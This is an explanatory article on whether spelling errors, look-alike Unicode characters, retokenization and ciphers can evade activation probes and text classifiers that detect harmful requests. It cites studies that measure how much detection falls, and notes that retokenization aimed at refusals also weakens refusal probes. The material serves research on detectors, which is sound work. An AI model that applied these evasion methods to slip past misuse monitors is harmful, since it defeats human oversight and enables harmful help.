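# Can changes of spelling, encoding or tokenization evade activation-based harm detectors?

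## What is an activation probe, and how could spelling affect it?

An activation probe is a small classifier that detects some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. AI developers train probes to spot harmful requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. The more familiar alternative is a text classifier, a separate detector that works from the words themselves and is often a second language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running a text classifier on every conversation could double the cost of a service if the classifier is as capable as the model it monitors. A probe costs far less because the monitored model has already computed the numbers it needs. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) found that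 linear probes, the simplest kind, performed about as well as a classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no additional computation.

A probe reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, rather than the text itself. Spelling can still affect the probe because it determines which numbers the model starts from, and a change in those can carry through to the activations. This can happen even though language models cope well with typing errors and disguised characters.

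### From characters to activations

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer divides it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model handles as single units. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, originally a data compression technique, which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to dividing words. The algorithm starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Each merge adds one entry to the tokenizer's vocabulary. Common words end up as one symbol, while rare words stay in several pieces.

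Current language models apply the same procedure to bytes, the units in which computers store characters. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The same text therefore always yields the same tokens, called its canonical tokenization. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Broken Tokens?* that the text can also be divided in other ways, and the number of these grows exponentially with its length.

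*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) uses the word "table" as an example. A tokenizer can represent it as the single token `_table`, where the underscore stands for the space before the word, or as the two tokens `_ta` and `ble`. Counting the space, the word has six characters with five gaps between them, so there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to split it. A split is valid only if every piece is in the tokenizer's vocabulary.

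The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Llama 2-7B, the model that Busigin and Pinter studied most closely, has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the combined information at each position. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers at one token position in one layer.

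If "table" is a single token, its residual stream starts as the list of numbers the model has learned for that word. If it is split into `_ta` and `ble`, each token has its own stream, and neither starts with anything specific to tables. The model has to put the word together at the second position, a process researchers call detokenization. It often succeeds, but the activations along the way differ from those for the intact word, and some difference can remain at the end.

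### How a linear probe decides

A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

h is an activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts w·h + b into a score p between 0 and 1. Developers train the probe by running labelled harmful and harmless prompts through the language model, collecting the activations, and adjusting w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. The detector flags an input when p exceeds a chosen threshold.

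Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to see how a small change can matter. Suppose that w = (2, −1), b = −1 and the threshold is 0.5. A harmful prompt in ordinary spelling produces h = (1.0, 0.6):

w·h + b = 2.0 − 0.6 − 1 = 0.4, so p ≈ 0.60 and the detector flags it.

The same prompt with a typing error produces h = (0.8, 0.8):

w·h + b = 1.6 − 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so p ≈ 0.45 and the prompt passes.

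The activation moved by about 0.28. If it had moved the same distance in another direction, to roughly (1.13, 0.85), the total would have stayed at about 0.4 and the detector would still have flagged the prompt. Whether the result changes depends on how far the activation moves along w and how close the input was to the threshold beforehand. A typing error can therefore change the probe's result without changing the model's answer, if it moves the activation in a direction that affects the probe but not the answer. Training the probe on correctly spelled text does little to prevent this, because that text contains no examples of how misspellings move the activation.

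### Readout positions

A prompt of 200 tokens produces 200 activations in every layer, and the designer has to choose which of them the probe will use. The simplest choice is the activation at the last token of the user's message. Attention can carry information from the whole message to that token, so its activation may be enough to summarise the message. Such a probe depends entirely on that one activation.

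Other designs combine many positions. Write zⱼ = w·hⱼ + b for the score at token j:

- **Mean:** the average of all the zⱼ.
- **Maximum:** the largest zⱼ.
- **Attention:** a weighted average, in which the probe learns a second list of numbers q and gives token j a weight proportional to exp(q·hⱼ).

For example, a message might have four tokens with scores of −2, −1, 3 and −2, where the third token carries most of the evidence of harm. The last-token score is −2, the mean is −0.5 and the maximum is 3. An attention probe with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 gives 1.6. If a misspelling lowers the third score from 3 to −1, the mean drops by 1, the attention score by 2.8 and the maximum by 4. The last-token score stays the same in this simplified case, although in a real model the misspelling would also affect later positions to some extent. A misspelling in the final word would affect the last-token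 probe most.

No method of combining token scores is safest in every case. Averaging dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage in a long prompt, and Kramár and colleagues designed probes based on maxima partly to avoid that. But when a few high-scoring tokens can determine the result, a technical term in an innocent question may be enough to raise an alarm, as He, Sel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*.

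### A probe for cyber misuse

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents the Iris Cyber Probe, a detector from November 2026 built with these parts. The AI company Reflection AI trained the probe to monitor its model Beam, an agent that answers questions but also runs commands and uses software tools in long sessions. Detecting misuse is difficult because legitimate security work and an attack can involve the same commands.

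At every token, the probe takes the activation entering one layer of Beam, a list of 5,120 numbers, and condenses it to 64 numbers. A small recurrent network combines these with its running memory of earlier tokens, and the logistic formula above converts the network's output into a score. The score should rise as soon as a request or an action becomes harmful and fall if Beam refuses, so that the service can step in partway through an answer.

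The team trained the probe on more than a million labelled chunks of conversation, each covering one request, action or explanation. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in the test sessions. A text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. When the team replayed recorded attacks on Beam, an estimated 0.56% succeeded and escaped detection, compared with 8.27% that succeeded without the probe. But the attacking program had received no feedback from the probe, so the replay could not measure how well the probe would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

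### Measuring a detector

The 93.1% figure was measured at one threshold. When Alfano and colleagues set the probe to flag at most 1% of harmless validation sessions, it caught only 65.0% of harmful chunks. Some harmless inputs score higher than some harmful ones, so a stricter limit on false alarms means more misses.

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags. The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of harmful inputs that it catches. Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones on a public service, so even a low FPR can produce many false alarms. With 100,000 harmless requests a day, an FPR of 1% means 1,000 false alarms. Researchers therefore often report the TPR at 1% FPR, which is the share of harmful inputs caught when the detector's threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless ones.

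AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is calculated without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector gives a random harmful input a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The curve plots the TPR against the FPR from 0 to 100%. The part below 1% FPR, where a real service may have to operate, can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC.

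A detector can have an excellent AUROC and still miss every harmful prompt at any threshold that flags only 1% of harmless ones. This happens if it scores 2% of harmless prompts above every harmful prompt and the other 98% below them all, which gives an AUROC of 0.98.

Real results show a milder form of the same effect. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a last-token probe on Llama-3.1-8B and then added about three ordinary typing errors to each test message. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but the TPR at 1% FPR fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed 146 of every thousand harmful messages instead of 26.

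The Iris probe shows a similar gap on plainly written text. On a set of 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests, it had an AUROC of 0.962, the highest of the six detectors compared, but caught only 67.6% of the harmful requests at the 1% setting. Three text classifiers did better than the probe when AUROC was restricted to FPRs below 10%.

A detector's actual FPR can differ from its stated one, because developers fix the threshold on one set of data and the rate may be different on another. In that same test, the threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless material flagged 2.0% of the harmless requests. Surface changes can also shift the rate. If altered harmless text also scores higher, the detector raises more false alarms, and a comparison that counts only the harmful inputs will not show the increase.

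### Four kinds of surface change

A surface change alters a text's characters, encoding or token boundaries but not its intended meaning. Four kinds matter here, and they affect the model's input differently.

| Change | What happens to "table" | Characters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | becomes "tavle" | change | change; their number may stay the same |
| Unicode substitution | looks the same, but one letter has a different code | change | change, often into more pieces |
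| Retokenization | stays "table", divided as `_ta` + `ble` | stay the same | change |
| Cipher | becomes "elbat" (written backwards) | change, usually throughout | change, usually throughout |

Misspellings are the most common kind of change and are mostly accidental. Their effect on the tokens depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary. Some typing errors replace one token with another without changing the token count. Others, such as a missing space or an extra letter, can make the tokenizer split the word differently. David and colleagues measured how far a typing error moves the activation at the altered word, using only errors that preserved the token count.

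Unicode, the international standard that assigns a code to every character, contains many characters that look alike, called homoglyphs. For example, the Latin "a" has the code U+0061 and the Cyrillic "а" has U+0430. paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* uses this pair to explain how someone could register a convincing imitation of another person's user name. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) describes ways to detect security problems of this sort, and its accompanying list maps about 6,565 characters to their visual equivalents. A human reader wouldn't notice a Cyrillic "а" in "table", but the letter consists of different bytes, so the tokenizer can't apply the merges that would have built `_table`.

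Retokenization splits the same text into different tokens without changing any characters. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, measure its extent by depth, the number of tokens added to the canonical split. Splitting `_table` into `_ta` + `ble`, for example, has depth 1. Retokenizing requires control over the token sequence, which users of an ordinary chat window don't have because the service runs the tokenizer. Retokenization lets researchers study the effect of changing the tokens while the text stays fixed. A typing error changes both, so either could cause a drop in detection. Retokenization would not affect a text classifier that receives the text and tokenizes it afresh.

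A cipher replaces or rearranges characters according to a rule. People can usually still read a text at sight after the other three changes, but a cipher hides the meaning from any person or model that has not been given the rule and cannot work it out.

### Four possible outcomes

Whether a surface change helps someone evade a detector depends on whether the model still understands the request well enough to respond as it would to the plain version, and whether the detector still flags it. For a harmful request, these two conditions give four combinations.

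| | Detector flags the request | Detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model understands it** | The safeguard works | The model can give harmful help without an alarm |
| **Model does not understand it** | An alarm, though the model could not have helped | No alarm, but no useful answer either |

Both cells on the right count as misses for the detector, but only the upper one is dangerous. An experiment that measures only the detector cannot distinguish between them.

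He and colleagues produced an example of each row with the same probe, which they tested on requests written in five ciphers. With the original Llama 3.1 model, the AUROC was about 0.60, not far above guessing. They attribute this to the model's inability to interpret the ciphers, which left little information about the requests' meaning in its activations. They then fine-tuned the model to handle the ciphers, and the probe, without retraining, reached an AUROC of up to 0.9885, against 0.999 on plain text. So the poor first result came mostly from requests the model could not have answered anyway.

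Models usually understand text with lighter changes. Zheng and colleagues tested three models on 20 benchmarks with randomly retokenized text, and the models kept 93.4%, 87.7% and 73.1% of their normal performance, with the strongest model keeping the most. But *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that robustness varied widely across languages, models and tasks, and that model strength alone did not explain it. The same change may therefore leave a request readable in one language but harmlessly confuse the model in another.

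A model that understands a request may still refuse it, but a change that weakens the detector can also weaken the refusal. Wolf and colleagues found that retokenization chosen to get past a model's refusals also lowered the accuracy of a linear probe for refusal. A probe for the topic of the prompt lost no more accuracy than it did under random retokenization of the same depth. The activations still showed what the request was about, but the signal that normally accompanies refusal was weaker.

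## How did misspellings and look-alike characters affect earlier text classifiers?

People respelled words to get past automated filters long before activation probes existed. Early filters compared the words in a message with a list of banned words, so changing one letter broke the match. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) describes how spammers misspelled words while keeping their emails readable, and how online communities did the same in response to automated censorship.

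On social media the practice became known as algospeak around 2021. In a poll the following year, almost one in three American social media users said they had swapped words for emojis or other wording to avoid moderation. Some algospeak makes only a surface change, replacing letters with digits or symbols, but writing "panini" for "pandemic" swaps in a different word that a reader has to know or guess from context. Much algospeak is harmless. People use it to discuss health or sexuality without having their posts hidden, so a detector that treated odd spelling as a sign of harm would flag many innocent posts.

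Classifiers that learn from labelled examples don't need an exact match, but they still depend on spelling. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short sentences to test hate-speech detectors, including five sets of hateful sentences with altered spelling. They tested two classifiers built from BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapted for classification, and Perspective, Google's commercial moderation service. The table gives the share of hateful sentences each one caught.

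| Spelling | First BERT classifier | Second BERT classifier | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, openly hateful | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 69.9% | 58.6% | 88.7% |
| Letters missing | 59.3% | 47.9% | 74.3% |
| Spaces between words missing | 68.1% | 51.1% | 80.1% |
| Spaces added inside words | 43.9% | 37.6% | 74.0% |
| Digits in place of letters | 48.0% | 43.9% | 68.2% |

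The comparison is approximate because the plain and respelled sets don't match sentence for sentence. The respelled sets also contain only hateful sentences, so they can't be used to measure a false-positive rate.

### Why one letter matters

Some of the early evidence on neural models came from machine translation. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, added spelling errors to the German text of TED talks and had several systems translate it into English. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures similarity to a human translation from 0 to 100. A system that used byte-pair encoding scored 34.22 on clean text. Swapping two neighbouring letters in every word of at least four letters reduced its score to 3.39. Human errors, taken from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing, reduced it to 10.68, although Belinkov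 and Bisk had such errors for only about 40% of the words. A native German speaker translated a heavily scrambled passage without difficulty.

Misspellings affect these models because the models learn associations for individual tokens. If "delightful" appears in many favourable film reviews, training adjusts the numbers for its token so that they push a review classifier towards "favourable". If the word is misspelled, the tokenizer may split it into several short pieces instead of one token. Those pieces appear in many unrelated words, or hardly anywhere, so what the model has learned about them has little to do with the meaning of "delightful".

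A look-alike letter causes the same problem without changing how the word looks. The model's vocabulary may include a token that contains the substituted character, but one that appeared in only a few training examples. If the vocabulary has no such token, many older tokenizers insert a placeholder for anything unknown. Tokenizers that work on bytes don't need the placeholder, but they can still break the word into rare pieces.

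The effect of a misspelling or look-alike character depends on the rest of the text. If a review calls a film delightful, moving and beautifully acted, a classifier that fails to recognize one of those words can still use the others, but a four-word review may contain no other evidence.

### Edits chosen to cause errors

Accidental typos fall on important and unimportant words alike, but someone trying to evade a classifier can choose which words to misspell. Pruthi and colleagues measured the worst case for classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. For each review, a program tried every permitted edit until the classifier's answer changed. Each edit affected one letter inside a word, never the first or last.

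A program searched for edits that would make a BERT classifier misjudge the sentiment of reviews. One edit per review cut the classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two cut it to 24.6%. Accuracy can fall below the 50% expected from guessing because the edits are chosen to cause errors. The reviews stayed readable, and in a check of 50 altered reviews that the classifier had got wrong, 48 still conveyed their original sentiment to people.

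An older type of classifier that handled only whole words was less accurate than BERT on clean text but lost less accuracy under attack, falling from 79.2% to 58.6% with one edit. It replaced almost every misspelling with the same placeholder, so most edits to a given word had the same effect. BERT divides words into pieces, and different misspellings can produce different pieces, which gives an attacker many more inputs to try. Pruthi and colleagues call this sensitivity and measure it by dividing the number of distinct inputs that reach the classifier by the number of altered versions of the sentence.

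Their defence was a second network that tried to restore the intended words before the classifier received them. It represented each word by its first letter, its last letter and the letters between them in no particular order, and used the neighbouring words to help identify it. The best version raised accuracy on text with one edit from 45.8% to 75.0%, but lowered accuracy on clean text by two points.

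When that version couldn't recognise a word, it substituted the neutral word "a", and it got 10.6% of words wrong in a separate test. Another version used a larger model for those words instead and got only 6.9% wrong, but accuracy under attack was slightly lower, at 73.0%. Substituting "a" discarded some information, but it also left an attacker with fewer distinct inputs to exploit.

### Look-alike characters

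Readers can spot a misspelling but may not notice a change of encoding. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) tested such changes on 250 toxic sentences. Five or fewer changes per sentence could reduce the performance of an IBM toxicity classifier by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on the classifier, probably because its tokenizer discarded them.

Look-alike characters still cause errors in some current detectors. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (October 2026), Creanga and Dinu tested a detector of AI-written text built from RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT. The detector judges authorship rather than harm, but it is also a token-based text classifier. They replaced a growing share of the characters in machine-written texts with look-alikes and counted how many texts the detector no longer flagged.

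| Share of characters replaced | Texts that evaded detection |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% (about 15 characters per text) | 13% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 30% | 41% |

Creanga and Dinu attribute the evasion to common tokens turning into rare or unknown ones. Two other results support this. Converting the look-alikes back to Latin letters before tokenization cut evasion from 41% to 2%. The detector also still caught 95% of the texts after another language model rewrote them three times to sound more human, so extensive rewording evaded it far less often than look-alike characters did.

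Arithmetic explains part of the curve's shape. If each letter has a 5% chance of replacement, about 23% of five-letter words contain at least one altered letter. At 20% the figure is 67%, and at 30% it is 83%. Each further replacement is therefore more likely to land in a word that is already altered. But this doesn't explain why evasion stopped at 41% while the share of altered words was still rising. One possibility is that the detector tends to classify unfamiliar text as machine-written. At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts.

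That false-positive rate also limits what we can infer from the evasion figures about a usable detector. Creanga and Dinu eliminated the false alarms by raising the threshold to 0.9999, but the detector then caught only 1.2% of machine-written text. They found no single threshold that worked well.

### A classifier that barely moved

In *Calling the Bluff* (August 2026), Yu, Jiang and colleagues obtained much steadier results with BRACE, a classifier that detects harm in chat dialogues. They used 60,000 dialogues, 47% in Chinese and 49.7% in English. For the surface tests, they altered 500 test dialogues and measured F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged dialogues that are harmful) and has a maximum of 1.

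| Change | F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.858 | |
| Characters replaced by ones that sound or look similar | 0.869 | +0.011 |
| Half of content words written in pinyin, the Latin spelling of Chinese | 0.857 | −0.001 |
| 30% of tokens replaced by English translations | 0.854 | −0.004 |
| 50% of tokens replaced by English translations | 0.854 | −0.004 |
| 30% of characters deleted at random | 0.776 | −0.082 |

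The small differences are weaker evidence of robustness than they look. Pinyin spelling and translation into English don't change text that is already in English. If the 500 dialogues had the same mix of languages as the full collection, those tests would have left about half of them unchanged, and the average would understate any effect on the Chinese half. F1 was also identical to four decimal places whether 30% or 50% of tokens were translated, which is odd. Deletion can affect text in any language, and it caused the only large drop. But a dialogue that has lost 30% of its characters may be hard for a person to follow too, so part of that drop could reflect lost meaning.

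An accuracy of 86% measured on 500 examples has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points, and the margin for F1 is probably similar. Comparing altered and unaltered versions of the same dialogues reduces this uncertainty, but Yu and colleagues don't estimate by how much. They warn against treating the rise of 0.011 as a real benefit.

### Why the results differ

The effect of an edit depends largely on which words it changes. Pruthi and colleagues searched for the most damaging edit, whereas most of the BRACE tests made changes without regard to the classifier's answer. *ContiGuard* (2026), a study of toxicity detectors, notes that altering words unrelated to toxicity has little effect, and it selects relevant words before building its test set. The BRACE tests did include one attack that searched for damaging changes, and it succeeded only 6% of the time. But that attack substituted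 whole words, so its result doesn't show how well deliberately chosen misspellings would work.

The damage also depends on how much of the text is changed, but not on that alone. In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026), deleting 15% of the characters in a sample of 3,000 tweets lowered the F1 of a RoBERTa classifier by 21 points, to 76%. BRACE lost only 8 points when Yu and colleagues deleted 30% of the characters. Length may partly explain the difference, since a tweet's classification can depend on one or two words, while BRACE received dialogues of at least 32 tokens, often with several turns. The tasks also differed, since the tweet classifier had to choose among several categories.

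Training data is another likely cause. According to *ContiGuard*, most toxicity datasets contain no deliberately altered text. The BRACE collection includes HateCheck, so its training data may have contained some of the respelled sentences described above. But training on one kind of error doesn't necessarily help with another. Belinkov and Bisk trained a translation model on German words with scrambled letters. It translated text with swapped letters almost as well as clean text, with a BLEU score of 33.44, but scored only 3.00 on text with keyboard errors.

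The ways to alter a word also differ between languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapted its spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin, because changes designed for the Latin alphabet don't carry over directly. For Korean, *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) compared five kinds of change. A classifier trained on altered Korean text misjudged 27% of examples when the spelling changed but the pronunciation stayed close to the original, 35% when the changes affected spacing or syllable structure, and 36% when they inserted symbols and emojis. In Polish, six kinds of surface change altered 8.7% of the predictions of a safety classifier described in *Baszta* (2026). Results from one language, or from a mixture of two, may therefore not apply to another.

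### What carries over to probes

A probe has the same problem at the input as earlier text classifiers, because the model it monitors also receives tokens. As with those classifiers, a probe that works despite random typing errors may fail on errors chosen to evade it, and test results in English may not hold in Korean.

The size of the older effects does not carry over to detectors built on current language models. BERT and RoBERTa are much smaller than these models and were trained on far less text. A larger model has more opportunity to learn common misspellings, and it may recover the intended word in its early layers. A probe on a later layer would then use activations in which the misspelling has already been largely corrected. A text classifier built from a large language model can benefit in the same way.

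Those early layers do roughly the same job as the word-recognition network that Pruthi and colleagues placed in front of their classifier. In their experiments, restoring more words didn't always give more protection, because protection also depended on how many distinct inputs to the classifier an attacker could still produce. Similarly, if different misspellings of a word leave slightly different activations even after the model has recognised it, an attacker can still look for one that lowers the probe's score.

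A respelled spam email or social media post succeeds if people can read it and the classifier fails to flag it. A respelled request to a language model, however, has to be understood by the same model whose activations the probe uses. If the model recovers the request's meaning, that meaning must be present somewhere in its activations, though not necessarily at the probe's readout position or in a form the probe has learned to detect.

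## How does a language model recognise a misspelled or split word?

A model combines the pieces of a split word mostly at the last piece, because that is the first position where information from all the pieces is available. In the models discussed here, attention brings in information only from earlier positions, so when "table" is split into `_ta` + `ble`, nothing from `ble` reaches `_ta`.

In most experiments on detokenization, researchers artificially split a word that the tokenizer would normally keep whole, then compare the resulting activation with the activation for the intact word.

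### Comparing a split word with the whole word

Busigin and Pinter call their measure of success canonicity. They run the model once on the whole word and once on the split version, take the activation at the word's last position in each run, and calculate the cosine similarity between the two:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the result is 24/25 = 0.96.

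The comparison in Llama 2-7B uses activations from the second-to-last layer, because the last layer reshapes the activation to predict the next token. Canonicity at the second-to-last layer predicts the model's behaviour well. When split words were sorted by canonicity into five equal groups, the top group had a mean canonicity of 0.97, and the model's most likely next token was the same as for the whole word in 78% of cases. In the bottom group, which had a mean of 0.65, it was the same in only 24% of cases.

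The same word can succeed or fail depending on where the split falls. After `_ad` + `vanced`, Llama 2-7B predicts nearly the same continuations as after the intact word "advanced", such as "technology". After `_advance` + `d`, it predicts "raft" and "iet". These make sense only if the final "d" begins a new word, "draft" or "diet". Busigin and Pinter found the same contrast in other words, which they picked from those with the largest difference between their best and worst splits:

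| Word | Better split | Canonicity | Worse split | Canonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | `_sh` + `own` | 0.96 | `_show` + `n` | 0.29 |
| median | `_med` + `ian` | 0.92 | `_media` + `n` | 0.26 |
| gender | `_g` + `ender` | 0.98 | `_ge` + `nder` | 0.36 |
| cried | `_c` + `ried` | 0.92 | `_cr` + `ied` | 0.29 |

A person would probably find "advance" + "d" or "show" + "n" the more natural division, so human readability is a poor guide to whether the model will recover a split word.

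### Two steps in an early layer

Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to find out which parts of the model do the assembling. They ran the model on two inputs, copied one component's output from the first run into the second, and let the second run finish normally. If the second run then behaved more like the first, the copied output carried information that affected the model's behaviour.

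In one set of 6,409 pairs, both split words ended in the same piece. For example, the model reconstructs "poor" well from `_po` + `or` (canonicity 0.91) but reconstructs "error" badly from `_err` + `or` (0.48). Since the last piece is the same, any difference at that position must come from the first piece, and only attention can bring it there. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one, then measured how closely the resulting activation resembled the one for the successful run's word ("poor" in this example).

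The patch had the largest effect at Layer 1, the model's second layer (numbering starts at zero). There it raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful run reached 0.91, so the patch closed 53% of the gap. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8%.

A second set of 6,254 pairs shared the first piece instead, as in `_fo` + `lder` (0.94) and `_fo` + `od` (0.51). Attention carried almost the same information in both runs. Copying its output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of Layer 1's feed-forward network closed 53%. The two identical percentages come from separate experiments, so they aren't shares of a single total.

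Together, the experiments suggest that attention carries a signal about the first piece to the last position, where the feed-forward network combines it with the piece already there. By itself, the signal points only slightly towards the whole word. Three of the layer's attention heads, units that each gather information from other positions in their own way, account for most of the signal.

Attention also passes information between separate words, but the effect here is much smaller. When Busigin and Pinter repeated the first experiment with pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", the patch closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

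Words split into more pieces take more layers to recognise. The activation at the last position contains most of the necessary information by Layer 2 for a word in two pieces, but not until Layer 6 for a word in six. The middle pieces pass the signal along, each about one layer later than the piece before it.

The same two steps appeared in all twelve models tested, but the number of layers they took depended on how the model represents word order. They took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, and five to ten in older designs that learn a separate code for each absolute position. Model size had no consistent effect on the number of layers.

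### Predicting whether recovery will succeed

The early activations also indicate whether the model will recover the word. Busigin and Pinter took the 20% of split words with the highest canonicity and the 20% with the lowest, averaged the early-layer activations of each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, and a new activation's score is how far it extends along that direction. This is a linear probe like those used to detect harm, but it detects successful word recognition.

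On Llama 2-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. These figures exclude the middle 60% of words, where success and failure are harder to tell apart, so the AUROC for all split words would probably be lower. Across the twelve models, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

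In the early layers, a probe trained on isolated words also worked on different words in sentences, with an AUROC of 0.91. In later layers, the activation includes more information from the rest of the sentence, and the direction learned from isolated words became much less useful. Busigin and Pinter suggest using such a probe to flag, before the model finishes its answer, words it has failed to recognise.

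### The inner lexicon

Tests that artificially split single-token words do not cover words that have no single token, including many names and technical terms. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested these words too in *From Tokens to Words*, and argue that language models have an inner lexicon that extends beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary.

The first experiment compared 10,000 real words with nonwords made by shuffling the pieces of real ones. A simple classifier using Llama 2-7B's middle-layer activations at the last piece told the two apart with 89% accuracy. At the second-to-last piece of longer words, accuracy was only 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The evidence that the pieces form a word is therefore concentrated at the last piece.

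Kaplan and colleagues then tried to identify the word from the activation at its last piece. If the word had a single token, they checked whether the activation was closer to that token's entry in the model's vocabulary than to any other entry. Other words have no such entry, so for these they wrote a new prompt to make the model repeat a word, inserted the activation into it, and checked whether the model produced the right word.

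| Input | Identified at the best layer | Identified at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token word, artificially split | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Single-token word with one typing error | about 40% | 66% |
| Word that always has several tokens | 64% | 77.4% |

In the last row, the model never reproduced the remaining 22.6% of words from any layer. It may still have had usable representations of them in a form that the repetition test can't extract. Llama 2-7B dates from 2023, and newer models may do better.

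The difference between the two columns matters because a typical probe uses only one layer. Kaplan and colleagues could identify no more than about 40% of the misspelled words from any single layer of Llama 2-7B, although 66% were identifiable in at least one layer. Results were also much worse for typing errors than for artificial splits. A split word still has all its letters in order, so the model only has to join the pieces, while a typing error removes or changes some of the evidence for which word was meant.

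Kaplan and colleagues also tested what the feed-forward networks contribute. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the feed-forward outputs that resembled the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could identify fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of outputs at random had little effect. When country names were split in two, the model gave the right capital 88% of the time. Deleting random outputs lowered this to 74%, and deleting those that resembled the country's name lowered it to 41%.

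Kaplan and colleagues interpret this as the model retrieving a stored word. Busigin and Pinter partly disagree. When they gradually increased the strength of the Layer 1 feed-forward output from zero to normal, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, without the jump they would expect if the network either found a stored entry or didn't. But Kaplan and colleagues describe their lexicon as soft, combining several vectors, so the two accounts may be fairly close. If the process is gradual, a model can also partly recover a word, leaving an activation somewhere between the right word and something else.

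The two studies also report different timing, but they measured different things. Busigin and Pinter found most of the necessary information by layer 2, while Kaplan and colleagues could identify split words reliably only from about layer 8, with a peak at layer 15. An activation may contain enough information for later layers to complete the word long before it resembles the word's vocabulary entry.

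Results from a newer method support this explanation. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani et al., 2026) passes a single activation through the model's remaining layers while blocking information from all other positions. In tests that included 18 language models, this generally revealed concepts at earlier layers than linear methods did. A linear probe doesn't use the layers after the one it reads, so it can miss information that the model can still use.

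### When every letter is a token

The most extreme way to retokenize a text is to make every character a separate token. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, split multiple-choice questions this way and looked for the original tokens in the activations. They counted a token as recovered if it was among the five vocabulary entries closest to the activation at any position in the text. The table shows results for a set of school science questions, with recovery measured at each model's best layer.

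| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Accuracy, single characters | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

To test whether the models need the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed the part of each activation that pointed towards the original token. Accuracy dropped sharply when they started removing it in the early layers but hardly changed when they started in the later ones, apparently because the model had already used the word to interpret the rest of the text. Blocking attention in the first five layers between letters of the same token reduced recovery, which fits the role of early attention in the experiments with split words.

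The number of tokens a model recovers doesn't explain how much accuracy it loses. Llama recovered more than Qwen but lost far more accuracy. Timing may be part of the reason, because Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest too late to help much. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, models with stronger early recovery lost less accuracy. But Yang and colleagues found no single design feature that explained the differences between families.

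Longer tokens were generally harder to recover. In Qwen, the share recovered fell from 86% for two-character tokens to 39% for those with five or more characters. Since the measure depends on resemblance to a vocabulary entry, it may have missed some words that were present in another form, which is plausible given Qwen's high accuracy.

### Are there special components for typing errors?

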